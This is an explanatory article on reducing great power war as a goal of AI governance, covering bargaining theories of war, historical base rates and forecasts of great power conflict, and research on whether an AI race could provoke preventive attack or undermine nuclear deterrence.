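# Reducing great power conflict as a goal of AI governance

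## What does it mean to make reducing great power conflict a goal of AI governance?

AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, policies, norms and institutions that determine how artificial intelligence affects society. Many people in the field want to reduce the risk of war between the world's most powerful states, and of the severe hostility that can lead to it. Such a war today could kill more people than the Second World War did. Rivalry also does harm even without war, because a government that fears falling behind in AI has reason to rush its own projects and distrust offers of joint rules.

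### Great powers, war and tension

A great power is a state able to project military and political influence worldwide. There is no official list. The political scientist Lind (2024) observes that scholars often argue over the rise and fall of great powers without saying how strong a state must be to count as one. Tse (2018), in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, used the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, instead lists the United States, China, Russia and India in its profile *Great power conflict*, judging that their size and technology make their foreign policy more likely to affect the long-run future. For AI, the United States and China matter most. Russia belongs on the list mainly because it has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and India because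 of its growing economy and its disputed border with China.

Great power conflict is direct military confrontation between these states. Researchers commonly call a clash a war once it causes 1,000 battle deaths in a year, and 80,000 Hours uses that threshold in its forecasts. Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another in border skirmishes in 2020, but the deaths fell far short of the threshold. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which has killed or wounded an estimated million people, is a war but not a great power conflict, because only one great power is fighting in it.

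Hostility short of fighting is called tension. The same profile uses a definition from the political scientist Barry O'Neill, roughly a shared worry that conflict is imminent. The profile also describes an imaginary "tension metre", similar to a thermometer, that would have read high for much of the Cold War and low in the years after the Soviet Union fell.

Someone who wants to reduce great power conflict may want to prevent a war, lower tension, or limit the damage if a war comes anyway. These are different aims, though people often treat them as one, and often that does no harm.

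There is a case for lowering tension even if war never breaks out. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, yet the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union also kept developing biological weapons for decades after it signed the 1972 treaty against them, and accidental releases from its facilities killed dozens of people. Tse compares great power conflict to tobacco, which raises the chance of death in many ways. Tension is also a risk factor, a condition that makes several other dangers more likely without directly causing any one of them.

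Work on limiting damage assumes that war is possible and aims to make the worst outcomes less likely, for instance through tighter control of nuclear weapons or international rules on military AI. This aim can conflict with preventing war. Some researchers hold that large nuclear arsenals have made the great powers less willing to fight one another. If they are right, the warheads that help prevent a war would also make it far worse if one broke out, so someone trying to prevent war might want to keep weapons that someone trying to limit its damage would cut.

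In AI governance, reducing great power conflict is an intermediate goal. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which asked specialists about 53 such goals in 2022, uses the term for a goal that is more specific than a high-level one but less specific than a particular intervention. A parallel it gives from global health is developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. For war, the high-level goal might be to reduce extreme AI risk, the intermediate goal to make war between the United States and China less likely, and the intervention a hotline for the two governments to ask each other about a suspected AI-driven cyberattack. The intermediate goal helps a funder choose between hotlines, treaties and expert talks. But someone then has to show both that the hotline makes war less likely and that making war less likely reduces the risk from AI.

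### Why states fight when a bargain would cost less

War is a puzzle because both sides lose soldiers and cities, when they would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting produces. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) turned this puzzle into a bargaining model that writers on AI and war still use.

Suppose two states must divide $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps its share. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth an average of $30 to each state, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Both do better by agreeing to any split that gives each more than $30, such as $31 and $69.

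More generally, let *p* be state A's chance of winning a prize worth 1, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B. War is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both gain from any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this bargaining range is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, so a costlier war leaves more room for a deal. A change in the balance of power moves the range but does not eliminate it. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, the range runs from $60 to $100, and B would still rather concede a share within that range than fight.

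The model assumes that leaders don't prefer a chance of winning everything to a guaranteed share, and that they can divide whatever is in dispute. The second assumption looks shakier because some things are hard to divide. Fearon notes that before the Franco-Prussian War, doubtless nobody thought of having two princes take turns on the Spanish throne. But states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal, and Fearon doubts that truly indivisible disputes explain many wars.

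If a better bargain nearly always exists, an explanation of war has to show why the two sides missed it. A leader's expectation of gaining from war isn't enough, since some settlement would have given that leader more. Fearon concludes that rational states miss the bargain for essentially two reasons. Either each has private information about its own strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they can find the bargain but can't trust each other to keep it. Fearon sets aside leaders who reason badly and leaders who escape the costs of war, though he thinks the second group is very important in practice.

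### Five ways the bargain fails

*The Five Reasons Wars Happen* (2022), written by the economist Christopher Blattman for the Modern War Institute, includes those leaders in its explanation of war. Blattman attributes wars to unchecked interests, intangible incentives, uncertainty, commitment problems and misperception, and he illustrates each with the Russian invasion of Ukraine.

Blattman warns that anyone who studies only the wars that happened will find vain leaders and old hatreds behind all of them. Europe had plenty of both in the fifteen years before 1914, yet its governments got through a French-British standoff in Sudan, Austria's seizure of Bosnia and two Balkan wars without a general war. Since these causes are common and general wars are rare, they can't explain such a war by themselves. A good explanation has to identify what removed the usual incentive to settle.

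Leaders have unchecked interests when they can decide on war without suffering its consequences. Vladimir Putin can send soldiers to Ukraine without having to weigh their interests, or those of Russian citizens, against the survival of the regime. In Fearon's example, a ruler who personally feels only $2 of the $20 cost will hold out for $48 instead of $30. Both sides would still prefer any deal from $48 to $70 to war, but the narrower range leaves less room for diplomatic mistakes. The range disappears only if a ruler gains more from the fighting itself than the other side would lose from it.

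People also fight for things that dividing territory can't provide, such as revenge, glory or freedom. These intangible incentives can be honorable. Ukrainians refused serious limits on their sovereignty in 2022, even though their army at first looked much weaker than Russia's, partly because they would not trade away an ideal.

Uncertainty can lead even careful leaders into war. Before the invasion, nobody knew how united the West would be or how well either army would fight. Rivals can't remove this uncertainty simply by telling each other how strong they are. A weak state gains by posing as a strong one, so its rival has good reason to discount what it says, and sometimes to call the bluff. In the extreme case, where both sides in the $100 example feel certain of victory, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy them both.

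A commitment problem arises when a bargain fails because a side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to honour it. Blattman suggests that this may help explain the timing of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine was acquiring drones and defensive missiles and drawing closer to Europe, and it could not convincingly promise Moscow that it would stop. Rapid progress in AI could put the United States and China in a similar position.

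Misperception, the last of the five, is plain error. It differs from uncertainty because someone willing to look at the available evidence could have judged better. Putin and his advisers, for example, badly underestimated how hard the war would be, in a system where officials disliked bringing the leader bad news.

The list is useful to AI governance because different failures call for different remedies. A hotline can clear up a misreading during a crisis, but it does little about a ruler who wants glory and nothing about a promise that a stronger state will later have no reason to keep. Blattman counts highly centralised power among the most dangerous things in the world because it makes all five failures worse, but he concedes that a country can do little about how centralised its rivals are. People who work on AI are therefore more likely to be able to help with uncertainty, misperception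 and commitment problems. All five explanations concern wars that somebody chooses. 80,000 Hours thinks most wars are of this kind, but allows that a false alarm or a faulty computer could also start one.

### Judging whether a goal deserves more effort

Almost everyone agrees that peace between the great powers is good, but whether one more person or dollar should go to it is a separate question. Many people in AI governance answer it by considering scale, neglectedness and tractability. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, traces this test to Holden Karnofsky around 2013. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do, neglectedness is how little effort it already receives, and tractability is how much of it a given amount of extra effort would solve. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global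 problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies the three to estimate the good done per extra person or dollar. Suppose 10,000 people work on a problem and doubling their number would solve 1 per cent of it. One more person then solves about a millionth of the problem. If only 100 people worked on it and doubling their number also solved 1 per cent, one more would solve about a ten-thousandth. Great power war does very well on scale but much less well on the other two counts, because governments already employ a great many people to prevent it and nobody has found an easy way to do so. The result also depends on how broadly one defines the problem. A narrow project picked for its promise, such as a crisis hotline for AI incidents, will tend to look better than great power war as a whole.

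Another difficulty is sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether achieving something would make outcomes better or worse. Luke Muehlhauser described this problem for AI in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might hand the lead to states with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of creating 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, which is worth 40 units on average. If the grant also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20. With great power conflict, the uncertainty is more about the means than the goal. For example, Tse cites the theory that trade favours peace while leaders expect it to continue, but that leaders who fear losing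 it may decide to fight before they grow weaker.

### How the goal entered AI governance

People feared great power war long before AI governance existed, and effective altruists did much to connect the two. In a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference in London, Tse discussed advanced AI as one of several concerns, along with space mining, nanotechnology, gene editing and geoengineering. Tse argued that hostile countries take greater risks to get a technology first. India had developed a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China, and a similar contest over AI could lead developers to neglect safety research. Tse was least sure how tractable the problem was, and mainly called for more research.

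By 2020 Open Philanthropy was funding the Wilson Center and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, partly to get governments better advice on technology competition between great powers. In 2021 a contributor to the EA Forum still complained of finding almost nothing written on how AI might cause a great power war. This was slightly unfair to specialists. Open Philanthropy had already funded AI governance work by Richard Danzig and Paul Scharre at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and 80,000 Hours now recommends papers by both to readers interested in great power war. But there was no established body of research tracing the steps from advanced AI to war.

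More research now examines how AI could lead to war between great powers. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and concludes that they, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive attack. Several Washington think tanks run programmes on AI and military risk. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, counts war between great powers among the four core risks in its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In it, Barnett and Scher (2025) list about 400 open questions and rate the danger of war under four possible futures. They rate it high if the United States runs a national project to win the race or if states hold one another back by threatening sabotage, and medium if governments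 mostly leave AI companies alone. They rate it low only if governments jointly build the means to halt dangerous AI development. These ratings are their own judgement, and they also favour a joint halt, mainly because they expect continued development to produce AI that nobody can control.

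## How likely is a great power war, and how bad could it be?

### Two wars a century

Over the past 500 years the great powers have fought about two major wars against one another per century. That makes the chance of such a war 2 per cent in an average year. If the chance never changes, and each year is independent of the one before, the chance of getting through 80 years without a war is 0.98 multiplied by itself 80 times, or about 20 per cent. The chance of at least one war is the rest:

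1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.80

This implies an 80 per cent chance of a great power war within the next 80 years. It also implies that the 80 years since the Second World War had a 20 per cent chance of passing without one even if nothing had made the world safer, so luck could plausibly explain the absence of such a war.

The figure of two a century is a rough estimate. It comes from scholars such as Jack Levy, who counted only wars that involved at least two-thirds of the great powers and killed on a very large scale. Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of great power conflict, averaged seven lists of such wars and got 1.5 a century. At that rate, the chance of 80 years without one was about 30 per cent. These counts also leave out fighting between only two great powers. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so if China was a great power at that time,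 the peace dates from 1953.

The late political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose book *Only the Dead* (2019) argues that war is not dying out, also used the 2 per cent figure. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, a page on Braumoeller's research, the world would need to go 150 years without such a war to establish a trend towards peace. At a constant risk of 2 per cent a year, the chance of that happening is just under 5 per cent (0.98¹⁵⁰), which meets the usual threshold for statistical significance.

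### Has war declined since 1945?

In 1986, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the "long peace". Many wars were fought elsewhere, but he was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had got through so many crises without fighting each other. Clare lists four common explanations. Nuclear weapons made war between the countries that had them ruinous. The share of countries that are democracies rose from under 10 per cent in 1945 to about half, and democracies almost never fight one another. The value of world exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, so a war would interrupt far more trade. And bodies such as the United Nations gave governments somewhere to negotiate.

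Some of these explanations fit the great powers better than others. Democracy can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war, and it gives no reason to expect peace between the United States and China. Trade reached a record high shortly before the First World War but didn't prevent it. Nuclear deterrence fits the Cold War best, though India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999 when both had nuclear weapons. Even if deterrence makes war less likely, it may not reduce the expected number of deaths. Suppose nuclear weapons make great power war *y* times rarer but *x* times deadlier. Expected deaths then fall only if *y* is larger than *x*, and Clare thinks it plausible that both are around ten.

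The Cold War also included some narrow escapes. On 27 October 1962, near the peak of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane lost his way near the North Pole because the northern lights hid the stars, and he flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect him. He found his way out before the fighters met. Close calls like this make the lack of a great power war during the Cold War weaker evidence that the world has become safer.

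In *The Decline of Conventional War*, a talk on the statistics of war, Spagat (2023) presented two opposing views of the future. One was the political scientist John Mueller's 1990 claim that war is becoming obsolete in the developed world. The other was a warning that a war deadlier than either World War could well happen within the listener's lifetime.

Braumoeller hoped the first view was right, but in an interview with 80,000 Hours he said he had tested three meanings of "decline of war" and found a decline in only one, and only at the end of the Cold War. For the most part, he saw no change in 200 years. He did find large differences between groups of states, and he thought international orders, such as the Concert of Europe after Napoleon, explained peace better than any general human progress.

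*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests whether chance alone could produce a long peace. Clauset took the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the standard Correlates of War dataset, kept their start dates, and gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list. He repeated this many times to simulate histories in which the odds of a large war never changed. In the real record, ten wars that killed at least 26,625 soldiers began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a peace as long and as quiet as the later period, and about 11 per cent contained a stretch as violent as the earlier one.

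On this model, the post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years before anyone could confidently distinguish it from chance. The model also gives a 43 per cent chance, in any century, of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Clauset allows that something may have changed since 1945, but claims that any change can't have been dramatic.

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel object in *After the Hemoclysm* that the Correlates of War list makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful, which hides any later decline in war. For the period before 1920, the list includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognised, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. It also starts after Napoleon's defeat. They instead use a newer dataset, Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, including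 those involving unrecognised states. Up to 1950, about 1.34 wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would have been below 1 in 10,000.

That is strong evidence that wars in general have become rarer, but the evidence is weaker for larger wars. There were 28 wars after 1950 that killed more than 4,178 soldiers, the median in the dataset, against an expected 40 or so. A count that low would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time if the rate had not changed. Wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers show no decline. There were ten in the 151 years up to 1950 and four in the 61 years after it, or about one every fifteen years in both periods. Spagat and colleagues rightly point out that with so few cases a real decline could easily go undetected. Still, the wars that have clearly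 become rarer are mostly far smaller than the ones that worry people in AI governance.

The decline also appears outside the new dataset. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) studied battle deaths in wars of all sizes between states, not only the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely date of a change for the better. Spagat and colleagues suggest that the Korean War contributed to the decline by teaching Washington and Moscow that overturning the status quo was dangerous and that they could keep a war limited. Each side had tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed at terrible cost.

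Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to divide war deaths by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no decline in the raw sizes of wars, but it finds that a person's risk of dying in battle probably fell from the late 1940s. Clauset objects that dividing by population assumes that a war in Yemen would get deadlier if Canada's population doubled. Spagat and colleagues compare the adjusted figure to a murder rate. India has many more murders than El Salvador, yet someone living in India is much less likely to be murdered. Both measures are reasonable, but the adjusted figure is better for judging how dangerous a period was to live in, while the raw number is more useful for judging how many people the next war might kill.

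In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, a review of Braumoeller's book, Reiter (2020) accepted the book's main finding but hoped that peace had only begun later than expected. Apart from Russia's undeclared fighting in Ukraine, Reiter counted no wars between states from 2003 to 2020, the longest such period since before Napoleon. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended that period less than two years later.

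### Putting a number on the risk

Since neither side can rule out the other's view, Clare gives some weight to both. He started with 65 per cent confidence that the risk had stayed at 2 per cent a year and 35 per cent confidence that it had dropped by four-fifths after 1945, to 0.4 per cent. The 77 years of peace up to 2022 had a 21 per cent chance if the risk was constant and a 73 per cent chance if it had dropped. Taking that peace into account roughly reverses the weights, to 35 per cent for constant risk and 65 per cent for the decline. Over another 77 years, the chance of war is 79 per cent at the constant risk and 27 per cent at the lower one. Clare's estimate for a major great power war by 2100 is the weighted average, 45 per cent. Starting with 80 per cent confidence in constant risk raises the estimate to 55 per cent, and starting with 40 per cent lowers it to 35 per cent.

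If the yearly risks stay constant, the same method gives only about 22 per cent by 2050, whereas Clare's headline estimate is about one in three. Part of the gap arises because the two figures cover different kinds of war. The lower one starts from the historical rate of very large wars, while the higher one covers any war between the profile's four great powers that passes the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths in a year. A short naval war over Taiwan could pass that threshold and still be far smaller than a world war.

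The figures also differ because the 22 per cent comes from history alone, while the one in three also reflects judgement about today's worse relations between the great powers, the dispute over Taiwan and the race for advanced AI. One in three by 2050 is about 1.5 per cent a year. If that rate continued, the chance of war by 2100 would be closer to 70 per cent than 45. The two estimates are compatible only if they describe different kinds of war, or if the next few decades are unusually dangerous. Clare does not say how much of the gap each reason explains.

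Clare also cites Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to people with good track records. His figures date from 2023, and most later figures are somewhat lower.

| War | Forecast in 2023 | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| World War III before 2050 | 20% (March) | 22% (September 2026) |
| United States–China before 2035 | 17% (June) | 15% (November 2025) |
| United States–Russia before 2050 | 20% (June) | 13.5% (November 2025) |
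| China–India before 2035 | 19% (June) | 15% (January 2025) |

These forecasts have changed a good deal over time. The forecast on TomL's 2021 Metaculus question, *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?*, had fallen to 9 per cent by December 2024 before it rose again. In November 2025, the question's page also showed 15 per cent for a war before 2050, which taken literally would mean no added risk in the fifteen years after 2035. The forecast on Stevens' 2021 question, *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?*, was likewise down at 9 per cent in January 2025, according to a Metaculus page that also gives the China–India figure.

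The forecast for a third world war is hard to reconcile with Clare's view. To count in Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, a war must kill more than ten million people and involve countries with a large share of the world's economy or population. If there is a one-in-three chance of any great power war by 2050 and a 22 per cent chance of one that deadly, then about two in three great power wars would have to kill more than ten million people. Clare expects the next one to cause fewer than a million casualties, so the forecasters either think war is likelier than he does or expect it to be far deadlier.

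A forecast of great power war can depend as much on the question's wording as on the forecasters' judgement. Matthew Barnett's 2020 question *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* had a typical forecast of 2048 in March 2023. It closed in April 2024 because the war had already happened under its rules, which counted a war between any two of the ten biggest military spenders. Ukraine's wartime budget had probably put it on that list beside Russia. A similar question with a different definition of great powers had a typical forecast of 2045 in September 2025.

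Surveys of experts add little. In one, 50 experts estimated the chance of war over the next twenty years. Their median estimates were 10 per cent for a war between the United States and China and 20 per cent for one between NATO and Russia. Clare distrusts the survey because the organisers did not publish who the experts were, how accurate their past forecasts had been or exactly what would count as a war.

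### Why a few wars kill so many

The median war among the 95 in the Correlates of War list killed about 8,000 soldiers, while the mean is about 334,000. The Second World War, with almost 17 million battle deaths, accounts for over half of all the deaths in the list. This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most wars are fairly small but a few account for most of the deaths.

Clauset fits the larger wars with a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in size makes a war rarer by the same factor. In his fit the factor is about 3.4, so a war with at least a million battle deaths is roughly a third as likely as one with at least 100,000. To illustrate, he imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. An estimate of the average height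 from a few thousand random people would probably be badly wrong, and so would an estimate of the next war's size from the last few wars.

Wars might become large because they start with intense fighting, last a long time or escalate. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, compared these explanations using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They found that escalation matters most. In each further year of war, the yearly death toll has roughly a 10 per cent chance of doubling and a 1 per cent chance of growing tenfold or more. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they pass about 500 deaths a year, but wars between states seemed as likely to escalate as to de-escalate, however large they had already become.

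This finding suggests that a limited clash between great powers may not stay limited. The evidence on wars between states is thin, though. Only 18 in the data lasted more than a year, so Clauset and colleagues used the pattern of escalation from civil wars and adjusted it until the results resembled the historical record.

Counts of battle deaths also leave out most of the harm. The Second World War killed about 66 million people in all, or roughly 3 per cent of the world's population. A war today could be worse and much faster. There are about 10,000 nuclear warheads, and a typical one is 15 to 20 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. A nuclear war could kill tens of millions of people within hours, leaving almost no time to negotiate an end to it.

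### From large wars to lasting damage

Braumoeller's own power law implies that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of growing until it kills everyone. Clauset's curve gives nearly the same answer. It covers the 51 of the 95 wars that killed at least 7,061 soldiers, and on it the chance that a war reaches size *x* shrinks in proportion to *x*^−0.53. Eight billion deaths is about 1.13 million times 7,061, so the chance for a given war is:

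51/95 × 1,130,000^−0.53 ≈ 1 in 3,000

In the dataset, a new war begins about every two years, which makes fifty wars a century. With a risk of 1 in 3,300 each time, the chance that at least one of them causes human extinction is:

1 − (1 − 1/3,300)⁵⁰ ≈ 1.5 per cent

Clare thinks this estimate is too high, although he sees errors in both directions. The data go back to wars fought with horses and cannon and leave out civilian deaths, which both suggest that the true risk is higher. If one civilian died for every soldier, four billion battle deaths would be enough to kill everyone. But the calculation extrapolates to wars hundreds of times larger than any that has happened. It is hard to see how armies could reach every farm in Australia with conventional weapons, or why leaders would keep fighting until nobody was left. Other heavy-tailed curves fit the known wars about as well and imply that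 a war of that size is much less likely. The calculation also treats all wars alike, so it gives a border clash between two small countries the same odds of ending humanity as a border clash between China and India.

The result is also very sensitive to the slope of the curve, which is set by the exponent. Clauset gives the exponent a margin of error of 0.07. Moving it by that much in either direction changes the risk per war from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 1,100. Over fifty wars, the risk would then be 0.6 per cent or more than 4 per cent.

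Clare's second method starts from weapons instead of past wars. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that nuclear weapons directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 0.01 per cent, and Clare guesses that half of this risk, or 0.005 per cent, comes through a major conflict. He then assumes that biological weapons, AI, weapons not yet invented and conventional war each add about the same amount. The five risks total 0.025 per cent, or 1 in 4,000.

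Combining the two methods, Clare estimates the chance of an extinction-level war this century at between 0.025 and 1 per cent. A war could also do lasting damage without killing everyone. It could destroy so much that civilisation collapsed, though he guesses that the survivors would eventually rebuild, or it could leave a dictatorship strong enough to entrench itself worldwide. Such wars are more likely than extinction-level ones, but their long-run effects are much harder to judge. The Second World War, for example, was followed by a wave of democratisation and new institutions built around human rights. Clare supposes that the risk of lasting damage from such wars might be about equal to the risk of extinction, so he doubles his range to between 0.05 and 2 per cent to cover both.

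That gives a 0.05 to 2 per cent chance that a great power war this century seriously damages humanity's long-term future. The range is wide, with the top forty times the bottom. Clare reached the upper end by extrapolating from 95 wars and then lowering the result by judgement. The lower end is one guess about nuclear weapons multiplied by five, and the doubling applied to both ends is also a guess.

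## Could the race for advanced AI lead one power to attack another?

Those forecasts rely heavily on past wars, and advanced AI could make the future unlike the past. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far surpass them. A country that built either one first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. A rival that expected this might start a preventive war to avoid facing a stronger enemy later.

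### Fighting now instead of weakening later

Fearon's bargaining model can show how large the expected loss of power has to be. Two states are dividing something worth 1 today, and everything they will divide in the future is worth *F*. One of them is in decline. If it fights now, it wins with probability *p*, takes both the present and the future prize if it wins, and pays a cost *c* either way. On average, fighting is worth:

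*p*(1 + *F*) − *c*

If it waits, its chance of winning falls to *p* − Δ, and it can expect only that share of the future. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer at most the whole of today's prize. Waiting is therefore worth no more than:

1 + (*p* − Δ)*F*

The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more, which simplifies to:

Δ*F* > 1 − *p* + *c*

A declining state weighs the share of the future it would lose by waiting against what it would give up by fighting. If it fights, it trades a certain prize today for a chance at one and suffers the war's losses. Because of the commitment problem, the rising state can't make up for the loss from waiting by promising a bigger share later.

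Suppose *p* is 0.5, *F* is 10 and *c* is 2. The right side is then 2.5, so the declining state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 0.25, from 0.5 to below 0.25. If the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and this raises *c* to 8, the fall would have to exceed 0.85, which is impossible when the chance starts at 0.5. With these values of *p* and *F*, any cost above 4.5 rules out a preventive war, however fast the rival is rising.

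The protection can fail if leaders put a higher value on the future, as they may when they expect to lose their country or their lives. If *F* is 20, a fall of more than 0.425 is enough to make them attack even when war costs 8.

The risk of attack therefore depends largely on whether AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate. A state with AI that could do this would lose 2 instead of 8 by attacking. A state that only expected its rival to gain such AI would have much to fear from waiting, but it would have to attack while the rival could still retaliate with its missiles.

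### Why preventive war looks unlikely

The fullest study of this danger comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked what would push a state towards a preventive attack and applied the answer to AGI. In a passage that Clark quotes in issue 430 of the AI newsletter *Import AI*, they list four variables: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

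The simple model already includes two of these, as Δ*F* and *c*. The other two correct its assumptions that a victory settles matters for good and that a stronger rival will always press its advantage. Bombing a research programme may only delay it, and leaders who doubt that a stronger rival would press its advantage have less reason to attack. RAND defines conflict broadly here, to include a rival making excessive demands once it is strong enough, even if it never fights.

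Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the study, repeats the second finding.

Based on the model, one possible reason for the difference is that a state that already has AGI may have new ways to attack that do it less harm, and it knows what it stands to lose. A state that is falling behind has to attack a rival that can still hit back, and it must guess what AGI will be able to do. If the United States gets to AGI first, it may be more tempted to attack than China, which should trouble people who see the problem mainly as restraining China.

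In the study, leaders' beliefs about AGI affect the risk of an attack more than any other factor. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the country in second place has time to catch up and less reason to panic. Clark sees this as a problem for anyone deciding whether to tell leaders how powerful AI may become.

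A RAND exercise supports the same conclusion. A simulated National Security Advisor led participants through a crisis over AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith report in *Infinite Potential* (2025) that players who saw a first-mover advantage in AGI wanted a more aggressive response. Players in a game risk nothing by being aggressive, so this is better evidence about how beliefs shape advice than about what a president would do.

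For now, leaders don't seem to hold the most dangerous beliefs. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, observes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But they quote Donald Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese official who took that literally would have reason to be alarmed.

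Even alarmed leaders don't always attack. The political scientist Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that AI causes a war only if it gives a leader a motive to use force and that leader then decides that using force is a good idea. Writers on AI often concentrate on the motive. Mueller, Burdette and two of their RAND colleagues had considered other routes to war in a July 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

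The history of nuclear weapons partly supports this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The United States has, however, attacked Iran's nuclear programme. Leaders are evidently more reluctant to attack than the model implies, but they are sometimes willing to do so.

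### Could AI cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent?

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The great powers protect theirs by putting warheads where an enemy can't easily destroy them all, such as on submarines and mobile launchers.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways in which AI might remove a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. It might reveal where submarines are hiding, track every mobile launcher, confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions, or make missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived the first strike. They distinguish these from lesser weapons, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear forces intact. Their case doesn't depend on any single weapon, because a country with superintelligence could speed up all military invention. They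 compare such a country to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of when states deploy AGI. In a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the more a state must stand to gain to justify a first strike, which helps keep the peace. In the model's AGI race, the loser ends up with almost nothing and can't retaliate. Holding back doesn't make either side safer, since the other may deploy a dangerous system anyway. The size of the possible disaster therefore has no effect on when a state deploys. This result follows from the assumption that the state that comes second loses almost everything.

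Fearon, in another chapter of the RAND collection, thinks that assumption is wrong. To overcome nuclear deterrence, a country would need either a first strike that disarms its enemy or a nearly perfect defence, and he expects AGI to provide neither.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. If there were 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A real attacker wouldn't know each step's chance of working. Fearon can't see how AGI could reliably estimate such an operation's chance of success, and a leader would need more than a hopeful guess before risking several cities.

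The defender can also make the task harder. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose routes at random so that no amount of intelligence can predict them. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, and Russia could move some into Lake Baikal. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that enough decoys may make combining the data from so many sensors too hard for any computer.

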